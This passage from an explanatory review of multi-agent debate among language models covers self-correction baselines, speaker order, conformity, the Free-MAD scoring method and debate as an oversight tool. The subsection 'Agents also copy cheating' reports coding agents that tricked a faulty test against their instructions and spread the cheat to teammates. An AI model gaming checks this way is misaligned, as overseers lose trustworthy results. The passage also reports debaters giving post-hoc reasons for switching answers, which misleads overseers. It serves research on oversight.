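Debate gives every model another chance to solve the problem, so it should be compared with a second attempt made without seeing other answers, as well as with a vote over the first answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of a second attempt from the effect of reading others' answers. They ran ten copies each of three small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, on two tests. GSM-Hard consists of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions on college physics and mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting.

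All ten copies answered independently and then revised their answers twice. In the debate condition, each copy read the nine others' answers, their stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of their reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each copy got the same kind of revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. A third condition replaced the others' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition, including self-correction, ended with a vote among the ten copies.

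On GSM-Hard, ten copies of Qwen scored 58.8% after debate. A vote over their first answers could have scored at most 39.7%, because no copy was right in round 0 on the remaining problems. Self-correction, in which the copies didn't read each other's answers, scored 61.0%, so the gain came from the second and third attempts, and reading the other copies' answers added nothing.

Across both tests, self-correction scored higher than debate for all three models.

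| Model and test | Debate: average copy → vote | Self-correction: average copy → vote | Tokens used by debate, relative to self-correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 56.1% → 58.8% | 54.0% → 61.0% | 3.4× |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 36.9% → 39.3% | 32.2% → 41.0% | 3.3× |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 14.4% → 20.7% | 37.3% → 48.3% | 2.2× |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 59.9% → 60.7% | 62.2% → 66.7% | 2.8× |
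| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 43.8% → 45.0% | 42.4% → 47.7% | 2.7× |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 59.0% → 62.0% | 63.5% → 65.3% | 2.2× |

(Bertalanič and Fortuna's abstract gives the range of token costs as 2.1 to 3.4 times. The two differences for Llama are small enough to be chance.)

The table also shows that voting generally adds less accuracy after debate than after self-correction, as the counting model predicts. In three of the six comparisons, the average copy was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the team was less accurate. The clearest case is Llama on GSM-Hard, where the copies averaged 36.9% after debate and 32.2% after self-correction. Voting added only 2.4 points after debate, compared with 8.8 after self-correction. Voting added more after debate only for Ministral on MMLU-Hard.

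Bertalanič and Fortuna emphasize correct answers that the vote discards. On 5.7% to 32.3% of questions, depending on the model and test, at least one copy had the right answer after debate but the team's final answer was wrong. This rate is a poor measure of the harm debate does, though. On MMLU-Hard, the vote among Qwen copies discarded a correct answer on 21.0% of questions after self-correction and 13.7% after debate, because more correct answers remained after self-correction. At least one Qwen copy was right on 87.7% of questions after self-correction, but on only 74.3% after debate. The drop matters to an overseer who investigates disagreements, because a disagreement can't lead to the right answer once no copy gives it.

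The worst losses came from Ministral on GSM-Hard, where a vote over its first answers was right on 27.7% of problems, compared with 20.7% after debate. In 100 cases, the team of Ministral copies got a problem right by self-correction but wrong by debate. In 56 of those cases, most of the copies had the right answer before the debate began.

Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard after reading solutions to unrelated problems, significantly better than the 58.8% it scored after reading solutions to the problem it was answering. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions may have helped by showing useful arithmetic or formatting. Even so, the relevant solutions should have been at least as useful if the copies were checking them carefully.

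Some set-ups did about as well as the full debate, or better, with fewer tokens. When each Qwen copy read only two of the others, accuracy was about the same and token use fell by more than half. On MMLU-Hard, a single Qwen copy allowed to write a longer answer scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while the ten-copy debate scored 60.7% with 17,401.

The evidence against debate among copies of the same small model is fairly consistent, but the size of debate's disadvantage depends on the settings. Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited answers on MMLU-Hard to 350 tokens, and by the last round of debate 82% of Ministral's responses were cut off before giving an answer. Raising the limit reduced self-correction's lead from 26.3 points to 3.3. With more randomness in Qwen's sampling, debate was no longer at a disadvantage on MMLU-Hard, scoring 61.7% against 60.0% for self-correction, a difference well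 within chance. A preliminary test on GSM-Hard with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model favoured self-correction again, by 63.0% to 58.6%.

### Who speaks first

When debaters speak in turn, the first answer can influence every later one. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured this in *When Order Matters*, using teams of one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. They tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks. Each debater spoke four times, and a vote over their last answers decided the result. The conditions differed only in whether the strong model spoke before or after the two weak ones.

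They had also asked each model for an answer outside the debate, which let them identify the questions on which the strong and weak models initially disagreed. Excluding debates that ended on a third answer, the team adopted the strong model's answer in 79.8% of these disagreements when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The team's accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. Alone, the strong model scored 62.3% and the weak models averaged 41.3%.

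Going last reduced the strong model's influence, but by less when it was much better than the weak models. A large lead in ability helped it win disagreements even when it went last.

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a less agreeable debater could overcome the disadvantage of speaking last. They prompted some debaters to have either low or high agreeableness, the personality trait of accommodating other people's views.

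| Change, with the strong model speaking last | Strong model's share of disagreements won | Team accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong model less agreeable | +9.6 points | +1.6 points |
| Strong model more agreeable | −11.1 points | −5.1 points |
| Weak models less agreeable | −4.8 points | −2.4 points |
| Weak models more agreeable | +3.8 points | no change |

Prompting the strong model to be less agreeable improved accuracy, but doing the same to the weak models reduced it. Giving the strong model more influence didn't always help. When it was made less agreeable and the weak models more agreeable, it prevailed in 71.4% of disagreements, but accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 68.1% when only the strong model's prompt changed. The weak models were apparently right often enough for their answers to be useful. None of these prompts worked as well as letting the strong model speak first, which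 requires no extra computation. Changing the prompts and changing the speaking order both require the overseer to know which model is stronger on the question.

Order can matter in simultaneous rounds too, because a program has to list the previous answers in some sequence. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found that answers near the end of the list had more influence. Placing the correct answers last raised a small Qwen model's accuracy by 22.8 points on two reasoning tasks. This is compatible with the first-speaker effect, because a first speaker affects what the others go on to write, while here the answers already exist and only their position in the prompt changes. Putting the correct answers last requires knowing which they are, so Zhang and colleagues also tried putting the most common answer last, which gave smaller gains. An overseer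 who only wants to avoid the bias can shuffle the list.

A model can also behave differently when debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the dilemmas that had most divided the forum's users. In simultaneous debates between two models, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28–41%.

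When the models spoke in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. It and Claude agreed in only 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90%, so in roughly a quarter of the dilemmas GPT-4.1 seems to have agreed because it had seen Claude's verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed immediately in only about 40%, less often than when they answered independently.

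Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates two tendencies, repeating one's own earlier verdict and following verdicts from the current round. Of the three models, GPT-4.1 showed both tendencies most strongly. Each matching verdict earlier in the round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by about 9, compared with 5 for Gemini and almost no effect for Claude. Such a model tends to keep its verdict once it has given one, but readily follows other models' verdicts if it hasn't. Asking it for an independent answer first would therefore make a large difference. The dilemmas have no agreed right answers, so the experiment can't show which order leads to better verdicts.

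Order does not always have a measurable effect. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) had three models discuss the effect of world events on inflation. Seeing statements from the current round, rather than only from the previous one, made no significant difference to how closely their forecasts converged. The study covered just 20 events and measured agreement, not accuracy.

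### Identical copies and mixed teams

Xu and colleagues' mixed teams beat their strongest member by four to six points, while teams of identical copies in the other experiments mostly did no better than a vote or self-correction. Part of this contrast comes from the baselines. The strong model speaks four times in Xu and colleagues' debates, but its solo score of 62.3% comes from a single answer. Since revising alone more than doubled Qwen's score on GSM-Hard, a strong model that revised its own answer three times might match the mixed team. A majority vote would be easy to beat here, because two copies of the weak model would usually agree and outvote the strong one.

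Even so, counting can't explain the mixed teams' results. The three members average about 48% accuracy on their own. Debaters that only counted answers should stay near that level, but the debates ended at 66–69%. The strong model also won most disagreements when it spoke last and was outnumbered two to one. The weak models may have recognised better reasoning when they read it, or the strong model may have kept its answer until they adopted it, and the final answers are consistent with both explanations.

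Identical copies of a model gain less from reading one another's answers than different models do. A copy that gets 844 for 24 × 36 can probably find the mistake on a second attempt, and if it can't, the other copies may well have the same difficulty. In a mixed team, one model's answer may include something the others would never have worked out alone. Mixing models helps for the same reason in parallel mode, and the same warning about adding much weaker models applies here.

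In both kinds of team, answers also spread for reasons unrelated to whether they are right, such as how many debaters hold them or who spoke first. An overseer can limit the damage by saving every model's independent answer before the debate, as Xu and colleagues did, and checking the questions on which a model changed its answer. If a debater switched from 12,312 to 12,027, it should point out an error in its original working in its last message. If the only reason it gives is that the others got 12,027, its agreement is no evidence that 12,027 is right.

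## Keeping models from simply agreeing (anti-conformity mode)

Anti-conformity mode tells each debater to keep its answer unless it finds a specific error in that answer. The instruction is worth giving if debaters often adopt each other's answers without good reason, and if it doesn't block too many useful corrections.

### How often debaters give up a right answer

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested ten teams of three models drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The models answered questions and then debated for two rounds, and the researchers compared a vote after the debate with a vote over the first answers. On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debating, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. Seven did worse on general knowledge and four on school mathematics.

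Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. The largest losses came in teams that included Mistral, the weakest of the three models. A team of two Llamas and one Mistral fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on general knowledge, even though Llama, the stronger model, had the majority. With one Llama and two Mistrals, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 28.0%, below the 34.0% Mistral scored alone.

Among debaters that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They were most likely to drop a right answer when nobody else on the team held it. The raw counts exaggerate the problem because a team that starts out 75% right has three times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. It can lose more than it gains even if its debaters are no more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one.

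Wynn and colleagues also tried telling the debaters that they would earn a payoff only for right answers. This didn't significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they increased. To help, a prompt probably has to tell debaters how to treat a disagreement, not just that being right matters.

In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) looked only at questions where the debaters disagreed at first and at least one was right. They counted how often the debate ended without all the debaters giving the right answer, and called this disagreement collapse. When two models debated common-sense questions without a judge, it happened on 80–86% of these questions. With three debaters, it happened on 43–52%. The name is a little misleading, because a debate in which both models keep their original answers also counts as a collapse.

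When a judge picked between two debaters' answers, the failure rate on the same benchmark was 36–41%. This is only modestly better than guessing, since a judge choosing at random between the two initial answers would fail half the time.

To test whether agreeableness was the cause, Yao and colleagues had another model rate how much each debater echoed the others instead of reasoning for itself. Debaters with higher ratings abandoned right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. For judges, the correlation between echoing and picking wrong answers was 0.64. But the researchers instructed the rating model to look for debaters that changed their responses to match others, so part of the correlation is built into the measure.

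### A changed answer is not proof of conformity

Models also change their answers when nobody has disagreed with them. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* measured how often this happens with five copies of GPT-4o. The copies answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions and disagreed on about a fifth of them. On 1,040 of those questions, each copy answered again in three separate conversations, all starting from its first answer.

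| What the copy saw before answering again | Share that changed their answer |
| --- | --- |
| Only its own first answer | 37.0% |
| The other copies' answers | 46.9% |
| The other copies' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

The researchers counted a change as conformity only if a copy kept its answer when asked alone but switched to another copy's answer after seeing the others' answers without their reasoning. Of the 2,436 changes made after seeing other answers, 960 met this test, so counting them all as conformity would overstate it by a factor of about 2.5.

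The copy went from right to wrong in only 295 of those 960 changes. It went from wrong to right in 349 and from one wrong answer to another in 316.

The control condition matters because some models change their answers much more often than others, even without debate. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked again alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The rate also depends on the prompt's wording. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A fair control therefore has to use the same wording as the debate prompt.

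Hu and Qu (2026) asked in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* whether models respond to other speakers or just to an answer that appears in the prompt. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read a short inserted text and answered again. In the main conditions, the inserted text was six lines that all gave the same wrong answer.

| Insertion | Share of right answers abandoned |
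| --- | --- |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| Wrong answer, from numbered people | 57.4% |
| Wrong answer, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| Wrong answer, from named peers in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| Wrong answer, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

An unattributed "The answer is B" swayed the models as much as the same claim from named people did. When the six lines gave an option that didn't exist, only 15.2% of right answers changed, so the models weren't just reacting to extra text. The unattributed lines also corrected 63.1% of wrong answers when they gave the right one.

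These rates are probably too high for a debater that reasons before it answers, because Hu and Qu read each answer directly from the model's next-token probabilities, without letting it work through the question. Still, their results suggest that hiding the debaters' names won't remove most of the pressure, because the answers stay in the prompt. In a smaller test with two of the models, six identical lines changed more right answers (74.7%) than six different named speakers did (62.7%). Copies of one model that repeat the same mistake could be just as persuasive as a team that reached it independently.

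Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that the reasons a debater gives for switching often come after the decision, so an overseer may not be able to tell conformity from real persuasion by reading them. They ran three copies of a small model in debate and compared them with copies that reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's responses. They then took the responses in which a copy changed its answer, cut them off before the first word of reasoning and made the copy answer at once.

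With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced answer already matched the changed answer in 65.4% of debate cases, but in only 22.3% of cases without other copies' answers. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma 4 E4B. So when a debater switches to 12,312 and gives 24 × 36 = 864 as the reason, the overseer should check the multiplication and not assume the explanation shows why it switched.

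Although Qwen decided early, it may have recognized a good argument as it read. Other copies' reasoning moved its preference more than twice as far as their bare answers did. However, debate raised the share of questions on which all three copies agreed on a wrong answer, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone. Batra and colleagues also converted the correlation between the copies' errors into a number of independent votes, as Kohli did for panels of judges. On questions that had initially divided the copies, three debaters were equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent votes after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70–2.10 for three copies that reconsidered alone.

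### Agents also copy cheating

Overseers increasingly check what agents do as well as what they answer, and agents can pick up bad conduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass this test only by writing code to trick it, which the instructions forbade. The honest options were to submit correct code anyway or to report the test. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected. A debater that reads other solutions before revising its own is in much the same position, though these agents weren't debating.

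In Vaid's tests, agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. After seeing a record of a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Every OpenAI model tested and two open models were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

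Marking the cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then read the record still cheated. An overseer who finds a bad answer in a debate should therefore remove it from what the other debaters read, not just label it wrong.

The agents may not have been following the group, because a teammate's cheat also showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. In line with this, showing single agents a working cheat with no author raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60, and adding that an accepted teammate had written it made no difference. Permission also mattered. When Vaid showed single agents no cheat and told them only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

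Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning about the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. But once the cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

### How Free-MAD works

*Free-MAD* combines an instruction to resist conformity with a new way of picking the final answer. It starts from a simple model of how a debater chooses:

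P(answer) = (1/Z) × P_in(answer) × exp(β × S(answer))

P_in is the probability that the debater would give the answer on its own. S measures how closely the answer matches what the others have said, and β measures how strongly the debater follows them. Z scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In the bottle problem, suppose a debater must choose between the right answer, 12,312, and the wrong one, 12,027. S is the number of other debaters that hold a given answer. The table gives the debater's chance of answering correctly in two situations.

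| β | Would be right 60% of the time alone; two others are wrong | Would be right 40% of the time alone; two others are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (follows the others) | 36% | 64% |
| 0 (ignores the others) | 60% | 40% |
| −0.5 (avoids the others' answer) | 80% | 20% |

Lowering β makes a debater less likely to switch to the majority's answer, whether or not its own answer is right. A debater with a negative β still isn't independent, because it avoids answers on the grounds that others hold them. To improve accuracy reliably, the instruction has to raise P_in for the right answer by getting the debater to check the working. *Free-MAD* aims to lower β and raise P_in for the right answer, but doesn't measure β or P_in separately.

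The procedure has three steps:

1. In round 0, each debater answers alone.
2. Each debater reads the others' responses along with the anti-conformity instruction, which also warns that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers. Besides looking for errors in the others' reasoning, it has to set out its own, check whether it made a similar mistake, and state whether it will change its answer and why.
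3. A program scores the answers from all the rounds, and the answer with the most points wins. It breaks ties at random.

One round of debate is usually enough, because the debaters don't need to reach agreement. The scoring rules use four weights, which are 20, 25, 30 and 20:

- Each answer in round 0 gets 20 points from each debater that gives it.
- In round k, a debater that keeps its answer adds 20/(k + 1) points to it.
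- A debater that changes its answer takes 25/(k + 1) points from the old answer and adds 30/(k + 1) points to the new one.

Dividing by k + 1 makes later rounds count for less, because debaters have had more time to influence one another by then.

Suppose four debaters first answer A, A, A and B, and two then switch from A to B. After round 0, A has 60 points and B has 20. In round 1, the two switches together take 25 points from A and give 30 to B. The other two debaters keep their answers, which adds 10 points to A and 10 to B. B wins by 60 points to 45, and it would also win a vote on the final answers by three to one.

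If five debaters first answer A, A, A, A and B, and two then switch from A to B, A still wins. A starts with 80 points, loses 25 and gains 20 from the two debaters that stay with it, which leaves 75. B again ends with 60, although it leads the last vote by three to two.

*Free-MAD* justifies these rules by arguing that a debater told not to conform will change its answer only when it has found a better one. The points don't quite follow that reasoning, because after one round a debater's new answer gets only half as much support from it as an unchanged answer would. A debater that never changed has given its answer 30 points, while one that changed has given 15 to the new answer and left 7.5 with the old one.

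If all the changes go from A to B, B wins only if the number of changes is more than four times A's lead among the debaters that never changed. So in a team of five or fewer, changes can only break a tie between the debaters that kept their answers.

This is a serious weakness when the debaters share a mistake. If four debaters all start with 12,027 and three of them discover that 24 × 36 is 864, the last vote is three to one for 12,312, but the score still favours 12,027 by 52.5 to 45.

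### What the instruction and the scoring each add

*Free-MAD* tests the instruction and the scoring separately as well as together. Average accuracy after one round was as follows.

| | Majority vote over the last answers | Score over all rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary debate prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Anti-conformity prompt | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the scoring. The anti-conformity prompt added 1.7 percentage points with a vote and 3.0 with the score. The score added 7.4 points with the ordinary prompt and 8.7 with the anti-conformity prompt. In a two-round test on six benchmarks, the anti-conformity prompt alone did not help, reaching 62.5% compared with 62.7% for the ordinary prompt. Adding the score raised these results to 70.4% and 69.2%, respectively.

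The experiment leaves out two baselines that could change its conclusion, a vote over the first answers and self-correction. Choi and colleagues found that a vote over the first answers often beats a vote over the final ones. The score weights first answers heavily, so some of its gain may come from undoing harm done by the debate. Most teams also had four members, which makes ties common in a majority vote but rare with the score. In another test, *Free-MAD* stopped half the debaters from reading the others' responses. Accuracy stayed high and in some cases rose slightly, which suggests that reading the responses hadn't helped much.

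The prompt also made some debaters worse. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, weaker models stuck with their own reasoning instead of switching to correct reasoning. In the two-round test, the prompt without the score lowered accuracy on these problems from 58.8% to 53.8%, though this is a difference of only four problems out of 80.

*Free-MAD* also reports that the ordinary prompt works better on logic and knowledge questions, because models that lack the relevant knowledge change their answers more or less at random when told to look for errors. The two-round results don't show this. With the score, the two prompts tied on both logic benchmarks, and the anti-conformity prompt was ahead by three questions out of 80 on cryptography. These tests don't make clear which prompt suits which kinds of question.

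One of the published transcripts shows how asking a debater for specific errors can go wrong. The task was to decode "HQFUBSWHG ZRUG" by moving each letter back three places, which gives "ENCRYPTED WORD". With the ordinary prompt, the debater accepted this answer. With the anti-conformity prompt, it said another debater was wrong to decode the second word as "WORD" and argued that the second word should also be "ENCRYPTED". It still picked the right option, but its objection would have given an overseer false information.

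A stronger debater might not invent errors like this. The experiments used Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 and far less capable than the models available in late 2026. How well the method works with current models is an open question.

### Other ways to keep a disagreement going

Some researchers adjust how much the debaters disagree instead of telling them all to resist. In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to solve the problem that a model correcting itself stops producing new ideas once it is confident in an answer. They had debaters answer each other "tit for tat" while a judge managed the debate and settled on a final solution. The method did well on difficult translations and on arithmetic problems with counter-intuitive answers, but only when the opposition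 was modest and the debate could stop early.

Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that vary how readily a model disagrees, from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony first. They then tried every combination in two-model debates. Teams of peacemakers generally did worst. The best teams often mixed the two roles, although two troublemakers did best when Qwen debated Llama on common-sense questions.

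The prompts could lower a debate's accuracy more than they could raise it. On common-sense questions, two copies of Qwen3-32B scored 83.6% without any such prompt and between 82.0% and 83.9% with one. Qwen and Llama together scored 81.0% without one and between 79.0% and 82.1% with one. The best scores are also slightly inflated, because Yao and colleagues picked them from dozens of combinations on the same questions. Changing the judge's place on the scale made little difference. Xu and colleagues found that making the weaker models less agreeable hurts results, which is another reason not to give every debater the same instruction.

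Another approach is to break up the majority. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often gave an obviously wrong answer after hearing others give it. For questions a model had answered correctly, they showed it the same wrong answer from up to nine other participants. The model conformed more as the group grew. When the participants gave a random mix of wrong answers instead, its accuracy hardly changed.

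Zhu and colleagues then added a devil's advocate, a participant who gives a different wrong answer from the rest of the group. In the bottle problem, this would mean adding someone who answers 11,900 to a group that has settled on 12,027. This made Llama 3 and Gemma 2 much more likely to keep the right answer. Mistral and Qwen2 conformed less to begin with, so they had less room to improve.

The devil's advocate also helped when a single user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B agreed with the user 25.2% of the time. When the prompt also included a different wrong answer, that rate fell to 12.4%, and accuracy rose from 74.8% to 87.6%.

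A related method avoids repetition by replacing the list of participants' answers with a single statement that everyone so far has chosen B. This also reduced conformity substantially, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that repeated text can matter more than who is speaking.

These tests don't show whether a model would also resist a group that was right. On the factual questions, the model always started out right and the others were always wrong, so resisting them could only help. In a real debate, the overseer doesn't know which side is wrong, and a devil's advocate might equally encourage a debater with the wrong answer of 12,027 to hold out against a group that has correctly answered 12,312.

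### Resisting wrong majorities without refusing corrections

How much a debater benefits from listening to the others depends on whether they are right. In one experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, the researchers used the answer key to control how many of the four other copies of the model were right. GPT-4o's accuracy was 5.6% when none of them was right, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

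In ordinary debates, copies that start out wrong often have no right answer to read. Among those that didn't change their answer when asked alone, 49% saw no right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Wrong copies that did see a right answer were more likely to adopt it than right copies were to adopt a wrong one. The rates were 33.1% and 24.4%, after adjusting for how much support each copy's first answer had. When the answers came with reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%.

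An anti-conformity instruction usually makes wrong debaters less likely to accept a correction and right debaters less likely to adopt a wrong answer. Whether that helps depends on how many debaters start out right. Suppose 32% of wrong debaters accept an available correction, 24% of right debaters adopt a wrong answer, and an instruction halves these rates to 16% and 12%.

| First answers | Net change in right answers without the instruction | With the instruction |
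| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 right, 400 wrong with a right answer available | 128 gained − 72 lost = +56 | 64 gained − 36 lost = +28 |
| 600 right, 200 wrong with a right answer available | 64 gained − 144 lost = −80 | 32 gained − 72 lost = −40 |

The same instruction halves the benefit of debate in the top row and the damage in the bottom row. It suits debaters that are usually right when they disagree with others and is a bad idea for those that are usually wrong.

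The researchers tried to give the instruction only to the debaters that needed it. They predicted which debaters were about to adopt another's answer, and gave the fifth most likely to do so a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. The researchers could predict fairly well which debaters would change their answers, but not whether the change would be an improvement.

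When they used the answer key to select copies that had started out right and were at high risk of conforming, the same kind of prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points. So the prompt does make models more independent, but it is hard to know when independence is a good thing.

A model's confidence is only a weak guide to whether it is simply agreeing. Zhu and colleagues found that models conform more when they are less sure of their first answer. But Hu and Qu found that first-answer confidence did little to predict which right answers a model would abandon, and that models were usually very confident in the wrong answer after switching.

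Telling debaters to follow reasons instead of the majority has limits too, because wrong answers can come with persuasive reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* tested this on cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when shown only the answer, and 87% when the answer came with a plausible argument. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

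An overseer can measure both sides of the trade-off on a few hundred questions with known answers:

1. Collect every debater's first answer, and keep the questions on which they disagree.
2. Ask each debater to answer again alone, using the wording of the debate prompt without the other answers.
3. In a separate conversation, show it the others' answers and reasoning and ask again.
4. Among debaters that kept their answer in step 2, work out what share of the right ones adopted a wrong answer in step 3, and what share of the wrong ones adopted a right answer that was available.
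5. Repeat the test with the anti-conformity instruction, and compare the final votes and the number of unanimous wrong answers as well as the two rates.

Step 4 needs separate percentages for debaters that start right and debaters that start wrong, because a plain count of changes would mostly reflect how many debaters started in each group. Step 5 matters because the group's answer doesn't always improve when individual answers do. In the GPT-4o experiment, individual copies were more accurate after reading the others' reasoning than after reconsidering alone, but a vote among them scored 77.35% in both cases.

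Where possible, an outside check should decide which debater changes its answer. If one debater answers 844 for 24 × 36 and another answers 864, a calculator can settle the question, and its result can go into the next round's prompt.

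## Arguing before a judge (adversarial debate)

Most disagreements can't be settled by a simple test, the way a calculator can settle whether 24 × 36 is 844 or 864. In adversarial debate, the debaters have to narrow the dispute to something a less knowledgeable judge can check, and whether they do depends largely on the rules.

### The rules a designer has to fix

Some of the best evidence about the rules comes from debates between people. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had human debaters argue over physics puzzles before judges unfamiliar with the concepts. One puzzle was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that free-form debates didn't work reliably,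 even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or kept repeating the most persuasive part of their case.

The team responded by adding rules to narrow the debate. Each debater makes a short argument of two to four claims and objects to the other's argument. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. These rules make evasion harder but reward vagueness, because a debater with 250 characters to make an argument can later claim to have meant whatever is most convenient. So the team added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer. This is easy to do with language models, because a program can leave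 the later messages out of the prompt.

Debaters can choose their sides, or the designer can assign them. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose, even if they choose the same answer. That way neither has to lie, and training doesn't require one model to try to fool the judge. Assigned sides are better for testing the debate rules, because people given a choice may simply tell the truth, and the test would then show little about whether a liar could win. The OpenAI team therefore had one debater defend the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. When checking a real answer, an overseer can't assign the honest side without already knowing which side is honest.

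Giving the judge two rival answers to compare avoids arguments about what counts as "true". A proposer and a critic suit work that has no natural rival, such as a long software patch. But presenting a case and attacking one aren't equally easy. In the OpenAI debates, the debate seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater presented a persuasive case and the honest one could only attack it than when the roles were reversed. The team's rules had each debater present a case and attack the other's.

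Making debaters commit to an answer at the start also helps. Irving and colleagues measured this with two programs that argued about images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels, which the debaters took turns revealing. The honest program won 88.9% of the time if its opponent had to name a wrong digit in advance, and 74.4% if the opponent could win with any wrong digit.

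Commitment also reduced the honest program's advantage from moving second, from 14 percentage points to 3. Simultaneous speeches avoid this kind of advantage, but then neither debater can answer what the other has just said. A designer can also run the debate twice with the order swapped, but this doubles the judge's reading.

More rounds let the debaters answer more objections. If the debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali had ended with the passport objection, the judge would never have heard about the expedited service. But a long debate can become impossible to follow, even if each step is easy to check. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the judge is still changing their mind at the end, the debate isn't working.

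Debaters often know things that the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a long document. They can quote short passages, but a program or the judge must be able to confirm that each quotation is genuine, or a liar could invent evidence. Even a small amount of verified evidence can help the judge a lot. In an informal game that Irving and colleagues played, two people who could see a photo argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog. Each could reveal one pixel to the judge and describe any others in words. If a description was false, the opponent could reveal that pixel and win, so a debater who left a description unchallenged effectively admitted that it was true.

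A designer also has to decide whether the judge may ask questions. Questions let the judge pursue a doubt that neither debater has addressed, but a debater's answers can steer what the judge asks next. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, which studies a person questioning a single model, adds that people make mistakes when they check the answers. If one failed check is enough to reject a claim, more checks catch more false claims but also reject more true ones. If the judge gets each check right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a true claim passes all five of five checks 77% of the time, but all twenty of twenty only 36% of the time.

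### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The case for debate is that a liar has to defend every part of an argument, while an honest opponent needs to show only one flaw. A debater with a wrong answer has to support it with other claims, and at least one of them must be false or fail to support the answer. The honest debater picks that claim and demands support for it, and the liar again has to offer something false. Eventually the dispute reaches a claim that the judge can check.

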